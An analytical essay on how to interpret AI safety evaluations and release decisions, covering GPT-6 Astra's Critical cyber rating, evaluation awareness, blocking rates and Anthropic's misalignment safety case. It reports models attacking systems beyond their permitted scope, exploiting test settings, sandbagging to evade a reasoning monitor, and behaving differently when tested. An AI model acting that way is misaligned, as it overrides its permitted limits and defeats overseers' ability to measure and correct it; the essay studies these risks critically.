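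How much a result of 0% means depends on the number of trials. If a model breaks the rules with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, the highest *p* still reasonably compatible with seeing no violations is approximately 3/*n*, the value at which this chance is about 5%. The true rate could therefore still be as high as 3% after 100 trials with no violations, or 0.3% after 1,000.

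OpenAI doesn't state the number of trials in the text of the card, but we can work out a minimum for Sol. In the updated version, Sol solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3% of cases. That requires at least one success, and one success rounds to 0.3% only if there were at least 286 trials. If Astra had that many, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%.

The improvement over Sol is therefore real. Even 50 clean trials would put Astra's rate below about 6%, far from Sol's 48%. But the test can't show that Astra never does this, and a rate of 1% would matter for a model that attempts very many such tasks. The bound could also be too low, because OpenAI used a subset of the ExploitGym problems and may have run each one many times. Ten runs of one problem provide less evidence than one run each of ten problems, since a model that behaves well once will probably do so again on the same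 problem.

The card does give the number of trials for some other tests in which nothing happened. "Dots" in the table are always-on agents powered by Astra.

| Test | Result | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints given to dots | No misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks | 2% |
| Malicious emails refined after each failure | No success in 2,638 attempts, made in 100 series | 0.1% of attempts, or 3% of series |
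| Apollo's test of false data labels, with the harm explained to Astra | No false labels in 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
| Irregular's seven hardest security challenges | None solved | 35% |

OpenAI reports the first of these as "0.00%", which looks much more precise than 151 tasks can justify. In the email test, an attacking model kept improving the same message, so attempts within a series were similar and 3% is the safer figure to quote. The rule of three is too rough for a sample as small as seven (it would give 43%), so the table uses the exact formula.

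The UK AI Security Institute tested the same tendency in a different way and got a different result. It placed Astra in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet. In some runs it contributed malicious code to open-source projects, or invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked targets outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

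Astra left a forbidden server alone in one setting and attacked strangers' software in another. OpenAI's 0% measures Astra's conduct towards two planted services in one kind of exercise, and OpenAI warns that it does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary. The institute's 12% also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted errors in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

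### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show differences in ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

Some of that score may also come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The launch announcement gives Astra's score on this version as 39.0%, while an appendix to the card gives 31.5%. Either score leaves room for the next model to do measurably better.

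Saturation does little harm if the developer already treats a model as dangerous. OpenAI thinks two of the biology benchmarks Astra passed may be saturated, but a harder test would hardly have changed its decision to apply safeguards at that level. Saturation is a problem when a developer wants to show that a model is still below a threshold, because this requires a test the model could fail. Such tests are running out for the most capable models. OpenAI retired both of the cybersecurity tests it had used for its High threshold, and replaced two of its three tests for the Critical threshold in biology.

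One of the retired biology tests had another defect. The model had to say which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and would not have found it from the final scores alone, since Astra scored 0%.

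Outside testers have faced the same limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend of earlier models and partly because of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own.

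METR (2026) based its view of Mythos 5.2's progress mainly on one research-engineering task and on information from Anthropic. It did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. As fewer tests remain hard enough for new models, outside assessments depend more on what the developer chooses to share.

### When the model recognises the test

An audit of conduct is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in normal use. A model that recognises a test may behave better because its behaviour appears to be graded, or worse because nothing in the test appears to be real.

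The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of conduct, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, so the method went beyond searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The percentages are the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that the readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

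By this definition, awareness affected something the model did in 43% of the transcripts. The main criticism from cheema is that the score doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 1% of the audits. If awareness had changed only trivial choices, the rate outside the audits might also be about 1%. If awareness had kept the model from misbehaving, the rate outside the audits could be many times higher. The published percentages are compatible with both. In addition, cheema says that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear even how common awareness was.

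As cheema notes, Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness and accepts that it lowers confidence in the safety findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and allows it to say when it suspects a test. If Claude did behave the same way, evaluation awareness would not harm the audits, but showing that it does requires the measurement that cheema asks for.

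Developers can roughly measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. For its 2025 card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour increased somewhat. For Astra, OpenAI took a simpler approach. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each carry out the last step with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

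Astra's stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain its advantage over Sol. The advantage might come from awareness that Astra left out of its written reasoning, which is shorter and less informative than Sol's. Apollo found written signs of awareness in about half of Astra's runs at maximum effort. Because of this and its short time with the model, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

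A model could also use its awareness to hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which specialists call *sandbagging*. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging, which weakens any argument that a model is safe because its scores are low.

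### What a developer has to report

McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called *STREAM* (2025), after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It was written for benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers, but most of it applies to other tests too. In outline, a developer should state:

- which threat model the test relates to, and what result would be a cause for concern;
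- how many questions or tasks the test has, what a typical one looks like, and how the answers were scored;
- which version of the model took the test, with what safeguards, tools and computing budget;
- the score, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty;
- how well people did on the same test, and who they were;
- what the developer concluded, and what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

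OpenAI's account of the virology benchmark covers most of this list. It gives the number and format of the questions, the experts' scores, the pass mark, and Astra's score with and without the adjustment for refusals, so a reader who disagrees with the pass mark can still use the result.

For the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise, the most useful additions would be the results of people who worked without the model and the feasibility score at which Anthropic would have considered the threshold crossed. Some details of such an exercise could help an attacker, so a developer may have good reason to show them only to outside reviewers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of participants in each group or to the threshold score.

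For the authorised-target test, OpenAI would need to add the number of different problems and the number of times each model attempted them. A reader could then calculate how high the true rate of misbehaviour could be despite the reported 0%.

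## How test results become a decision to release

AI developers turn test results into decisions with if-then rules. If a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. Companies can commit to these rules before the dangerous model exists, when they have no launch to protect. The rules also avoid requiring unnecessary precautions for weaker models.

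OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an if-then rule for its High threshold and another for Critical. Under both rules, safeguards are good enough once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Tests can measure, at least roughly, the abilities that trigger each rule, but OpenAI sets no numerical limit for the risk, whereas aircraft designers have to meet numerical failure limits. A model can therefore cross any threshold and still be released if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough.

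Deciding whether the "if" half has been met also takes judgement. OpenAI can't safely test whether a model could help an expert create a new biological weapon, so it uses harmless substitutes. One test asked GPT-6 Astra to predict how well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would package genetic material. OpenAI had decided that a rank correlation of 0.600 between predictions and laboratory results would be a warning sign, and Astra reached 0.528. Astra also stayed below the thresholds on the other three tests in the set, so OpenAI concluded that it had not reached Critical in biology. OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds are preliminary and that most were difficult to set, and Astra's gene-therapy result would have counted as a warning sign if the threshold had been 0.5.

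### The thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases the thresholds for three dangers. The OpenAI entries are based on its wording from April 2025, and the Google DeepMind entries on its wording from September 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Danger | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives beginners meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2: significantly helps with novel weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
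| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Covered in a separate part of the system card | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
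| Automated AI research | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Fully automates the work of large, first-rate research teams, or speeds it up dramatically | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any Google team that works on improving AI at a similar cost |

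AI companies' labels for risk levels don't match. OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 describe almost the same situation, in which a model could help a beginner make a known weapon. Google's biology level has "critical" in its name, but it is closer to these two than to OpenAI's Critical level.

Google's wording also refers to *expected harm*, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. The threshold is therefore closer to a measure of risk, but tests of the model alone cannot establish whether the model has crossed it.

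A company may also use more than one set of levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not categories in the Preparedness Framework. It also has a separate step for deciding whether to accept a systemic risk.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides. The board of directors can reverse the decision. For Astra, the group and the leadership had an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI included only a summary of it in the public card, leaving out details that might help attackers.

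Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Under the versions in force in 2025, that officer and the chief executive made the final decision, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the directors. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must judge the case for a model's safety adequate before general release.

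OpenAI's safety advisers can't veto a release, and neither can an outside tester at any of the three companies. The people who can stop a release are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. They may still decide well, but a statement in a card that the safeguards are sufficient is the developer's opinion of its own product.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

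OpenAI had already slowed down when Astra's results came in. After its models broke into Hugging Face last summer, it spent two weeks making its training systems more secure. During that time, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error. Astra had no part in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training.

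On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

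These measures used computing power and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. The company expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it was false. At publication, many Astra workloads and OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

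OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first the company had given a model. The evidence included the attack on a browser and another on a hardened operating system, in which Astra started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control within 12 hours. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark.

Some of the evidence was less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of hard challenges and Astra solved 39%, but neither solved any in the top category. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. One requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two targets from its own expert tests, one browser and one operating system. The other requires the model to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, but not on many of them.

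OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The public version had the full set of cyber safeguards. A small group of testers got the more advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue already existed in August, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that members could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters.

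The access tier strongly affects which requests Astra completes. Defenders sometimes write a demonstration attack to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests. For demonstration attacks, safety therefore depends largely on whom OpenAI admits to the programme and whether it notices a stolen account. Members must turn on extra account security to use the Blue version.

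OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for everyone else. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Detectors check the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful, and a fast classifier passes suspicious conversations to a slower model that can block the answer. Accounts with a pattern of worrying requests may get a stricter version of Astra or lose access. A separate monitor looks for harmful actions that the user never asked for.

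Four outside firms tried to get past these protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added countermeasures. It expects that some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request will always exist, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### The UK institute's test

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review and the network had no deliberately planted way in. Building and securing it took five months.

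*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But all the runs attacked the same network, so they are weaker evidence about other networks.

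Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test conditions favoured the models in three ways. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might well notice an intruder over 15 hours. Because of the head start, the result doesn't show how the models would have done against the network as designed.

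The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This finding is valuable because it comes from outside the company, but it appeared 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. It also confirms only the "if" half of the rule, because the test left out the safeguards on which OpenAI's case for release depended. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the week before its launch, but the public learned the results two weeks after the launch.

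### What the rating changed

Comparing models within the GPT-6 family gives the best indication of the rating's effect. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High in cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Astra got stronger ones. OpenAI encrypted its stored versions, required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, restricted its early internal use, and monitored its use of tools inside and outside the company. OpenAI might have taken some of these steps anyway after the Hugging Face break-in, which had prompted the two-week training pause before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical.

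The rating did not stop the release, and under OpenAI's rules it was not meant to. The threshold is based on what a model could do without safeguards, and a company that can contain a dangerous ability has a good argument for letting people use the rest of the model. Defenders also need strong tools to find flaws before attackers do. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards, and the public can't check that last judgment against any stated limit.

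Critical is also the highest level. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra to break into the institute's network, yet the two have the same rating. Under the current framework, further progress in cyber ability will not trigger a new requirement, though OpenAI can still choose to strengthen the safeguards.

Axios reported on 18 August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said the new approach would cover training as well as deployment.

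### Why a blocking rate is not a risk estimate

Developers often argue that their safeguards are sufficient by citing the percentage of harmful requests the safeguards stop. SecureBio, for example, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Such figures are useful for comparing safeguards and seeing how often they block legitimate users' requests, but they don't show how much harm to expect.

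About 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products each week. The other figures in this example are invented. If one user in 10 million attempts serious misuse each week, there are 120 attempts a week. A filter that stops 99% of them lets through about 1.2 a week, or 62 a year.

The risk from 62 successes a year depends on how often a success leads to a real attack and how much harm that attack does. If one success in a thousand leads to an attack, there will be one about every 16 years. If one in a million does, there will be one about every 16,000 years, even though the filter is equally good. Most people could not tolerate an attack that started a pandemic every 16 years, but they could tolerate one that took a shop's website offline for a day.

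The example also assumes that people give up after one refusal. If each of the 120 users tries ten times, and each try independently has a 1% chance of success, almost 10% of them will succeed at least once, which is 11 or 12 people a week instead of one. The blocking rate per person can therefore be very different from the blocking rate per request. A developer can bring the number of successful users down by suspending accounts after repeated attempts.

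OpenAI's threat models partly address how high a blocking rate needs to be. In biology, the company expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help at many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. That argument is much weaker in cybersecurity, where one of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios is a self-spreading attack on widely used software. A single success could be enough to cause it. Without this kind of reasoning alongside a blocking rate, a reader can't tell whether even 99.9% is high enough.

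### Eleven months without a blocking filter

A filter can only stop requests that pass through it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that traffic from its human-feedback vendors had run for about eleven months without biology filters that could block requests. These vendors are outside firms whose workers judge a model's answers to help train it.

Small gaps in a filter's coverage matter more when the filter is good. Suppose that, in the invented example, 1% of the attempts reach the model by a route that has no filter. The number that get through each week then rises from 1.2 to about 2.4, while every test of the filter still shows it blocking 99%.

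Anthropic's vendors are far fewer than its public users and easier to identify, so the gap probably added less risk than an equally long gap in a public product would have. But it lasted for most of a year, and someone with bad intentions could have taken a job at a vendor. Nobody could have discovered the gap from the filter's test scores, which don't show where the filter is running.

A card can reduce this problem by listing what each safeguard covers. OpenAI does this for the monitor that looks for unrequested harmful actions. The monitor doesn't run on one of the interfaces that software developers use to reach Astra, and on another it can't automatically pause certain requests. OpenAI also warns that harm can occur before the monitor steps in. Such a list describes the intended coverage, so the AI developer still has to check regularly that the safeguard is on everywhere it should be.

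### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A developer can also change the "if" half of the rule. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which have become more frequent. The company issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

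The largest change came in February, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. GovAI explains that in the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. A later version, with "ASL-3" safeguards, kept a clear rule that Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 also gave a larger role to risk reports and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

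Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's shortcomings in two years of using it, and wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. It also argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued.

On 26 May, Anthropic used version 3.3 to revise the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-2. It published the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and has since judged that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2.

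Critics object that a threshold is worth little if the company can rewrite it when a model gets close to it. The threshold was meant to bind the company at that point, when stopping would be expensive. One reply is that people wrote the early thresholds before they had seen such models, and some of the wording turned out to be too vague to test, so correcting it is better than pretending to apply it. Both arguments are reasonable, and readers can't tell from the date of a revision which one fits a particular case.

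OpenAI has faced similar criticism over *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements for minimising risk. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse, and said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high. Less than a year and a half after the update, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that threshold, and the level of assurance required is still unclear.

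Companies could answer much of the objection by assessing the current model against both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. If the model falls below both thresholds, the revision did not affect the decision. If it would have crossed the old one, readers can judge the company's reasons for changing it. For now, readers have to compare the old and new wording themselves. Anthropic provides marked-up copies for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but its list of versions shows none for 3.0, which changed the most.

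## How to judge the claim that remaining risk is low

When Anthropic releases a model, it sums up the remaining risk in a word or two, such as "low". That word is the conclusion of an argument, so a reader has to check the argument as well as the test results.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have written them for decades. The writer starts with the conclusion, splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps splitting until a test, an inspection or a record supports each one.

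The parents with the garden pond could write a safety case for letting their child play outside this afternoon. They might claim that the fence has no gaps, that the child can't open the gate, and that the garden has no other deep water. They could check the fence by walking along it, and the gate by watching the child try to open it.

The evidence may be poor, for instance because the child was tired on the day of the latch test. The list of claims may also be incomplete, because nobody thought of the rain barrel behind the shed. Less obviously, several claims can depend on one assumption. If the parents trust both the back door and the gate because the child can't work a latch, they seem to have two barriers, but a child who learns to work a latch will get through both.

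### Anthropic's eight claims

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes close to a safety case. It covers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight pathways. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage particular safety projects, plant flaws in code for later models to exploit, or poison later models' training data. It could also copy itself out of the company, run unauthorised copies inside the company, or interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

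The argument mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic calls a form of misalignment *known* if there is reason to think it exists, and *unknown* otherwise. *Pervasive* misalignment affects behaviour in a broad range of situations, so training or testing would probably reveal it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

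In order, and slightly simplified, the eight claims are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
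5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would be likely to prevent the harm.
6. If unknown pervasive misalignment did so, Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways outside the list of eight add little risk.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately is low.

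Anthropic combines the claims in a formula that estimates the risk from known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment, then adds the three results. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent. Claims 2 to 6 supply the values, and Claims 7 and 8 are meant to show that the formula leaves out little. Claim 1 is not part of the formula, but it supports most of the values.

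Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the formula is true by definition. Nobody knows how to measure most of its parts, and Anthropic fills them in with phrases such as "somewhat likely". The formula is still useful because it shows readers which judgements the conclusion depends on.

### Which claims carry the conclusion

Claim 1 is the most important. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for serious misalignment and didn't find it, which is good evidence only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and it lists as a limitation of its argument that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

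Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which models did badly at skills a secretive model would need. They struggled to reason without writing their thoughts down, to leave incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, to disguise their actions, and to misbehave only at well-chosen moments. A model with strong covert capabilities might have recognised these tests and failed them on purpose. Mowshowitz doubts the value of the evidence for this reason, but thinks the claim is probably true for now.

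Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and that Anthropic would prevent 60% of the resulting harm. Multiplying the 1% chance by the 40% of harm not prevented gives 0.4%. If models can hide what they do, both estimates are wrong. The chance might really be 10%, and Anthropic might prevent only 10% of the harm, which gives 9%. The risk is then more than twenty times as large because of one wrong assumption, that models can't hide what they do. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 on similar grounds, because misalignment that has escaped detection is also likely to have escaped prevention.

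Claim 5 also depends partly on Claim 1. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. This argument is strong if the attempts are independent. If monitors had a 20% chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But a model that could tell when monitors were watching would make its attempts at other times, so extra attempts would add little to the chance of catching it.

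Mowshowitz argues that Claim 7 fails for a different reason. Anthropic built its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so their success against those eight is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth. The section also leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work, through which a model can corrupt safety research without intending to. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face last summer, much of the damage was incidental, in Mowshowitz's view, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

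The conclusion that risk is low also depends heavily on claim 3, because Anthropic has only modest confidence that it could contain pervasive misalignment if it existed. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, an examination of the training process, and its alignment tests. Outsiders can assess the alignment tests better than the other evidence, because system cards describe many of the tests.

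### What "low" means, and why the rating rose

Anthropic rates the *expected* catastrophic harm, so a model can have a low rating even if it often misbehaves in small ways or has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster.

Mowshowitz found no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic called the risk very low but not completely negligible. For Claude Mythos Preview, it kept the label but judged the risk to be greater, calling it "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic changed the label to "low". From these labels, readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it went from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

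The change in August followed several incidents in outside cybersecurity tests, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A configuration error in an outside firm's test environment had given the models internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The models ran without cyber safeguards in all of these tests.

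Anthropic blamed the break-ins on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a letter to Congress, it gave a milder explanation, that they were best understood as a result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back this explanation, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

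Misconfigured tests gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three of those cases the models broke into real systems. That rate is low, about one in 47,000, but the delay in finding the break-ins matters more for Anthropic's safety argument, which assumes that the company would notice serious misbehaviour in time to act. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in a large retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

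Anthropic published the report on 14 August and raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had grown.

Raising the rating was sensible, because a surprise suggests a flaw in the argument even if nobody can yet say which step is wrong. But the rating then depends on an unstated amount of caution as well as the eight claims, and readers can't check whether that caution was enough. Claim 8 also makes "very low" hard to defend, because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz, who had expected stronger arguments, leaned towards "medium" and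 came away slightly less confident than before.

### METR's verdict on the misalignment argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

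A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it isn't inclined to, or that somebody would stop it. METR mostly accepted the first argument, which weakens as models become more capable. The report describes the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. By the time METR's review came out, 97 days later, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed within three weeks. The July rating doesn't automatically apply to these newer models, even if their alignment is no worse.

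METR had already assessed the conclusion and the argument separately in an earlier review. In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, partly based on a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

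METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. The headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would have been true, but it might have led readers to think that Anthropic had justified the rating.

### The early-warning threshold and the figure of 1.97

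The August report also covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work and society can't keep up. Anthropic set a threshold as an early warning. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses it if overall progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to extra computing power or other inputs. Anthropic worries most about a far more extreme scenario, in which AI research feeds on itself and produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year.

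In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

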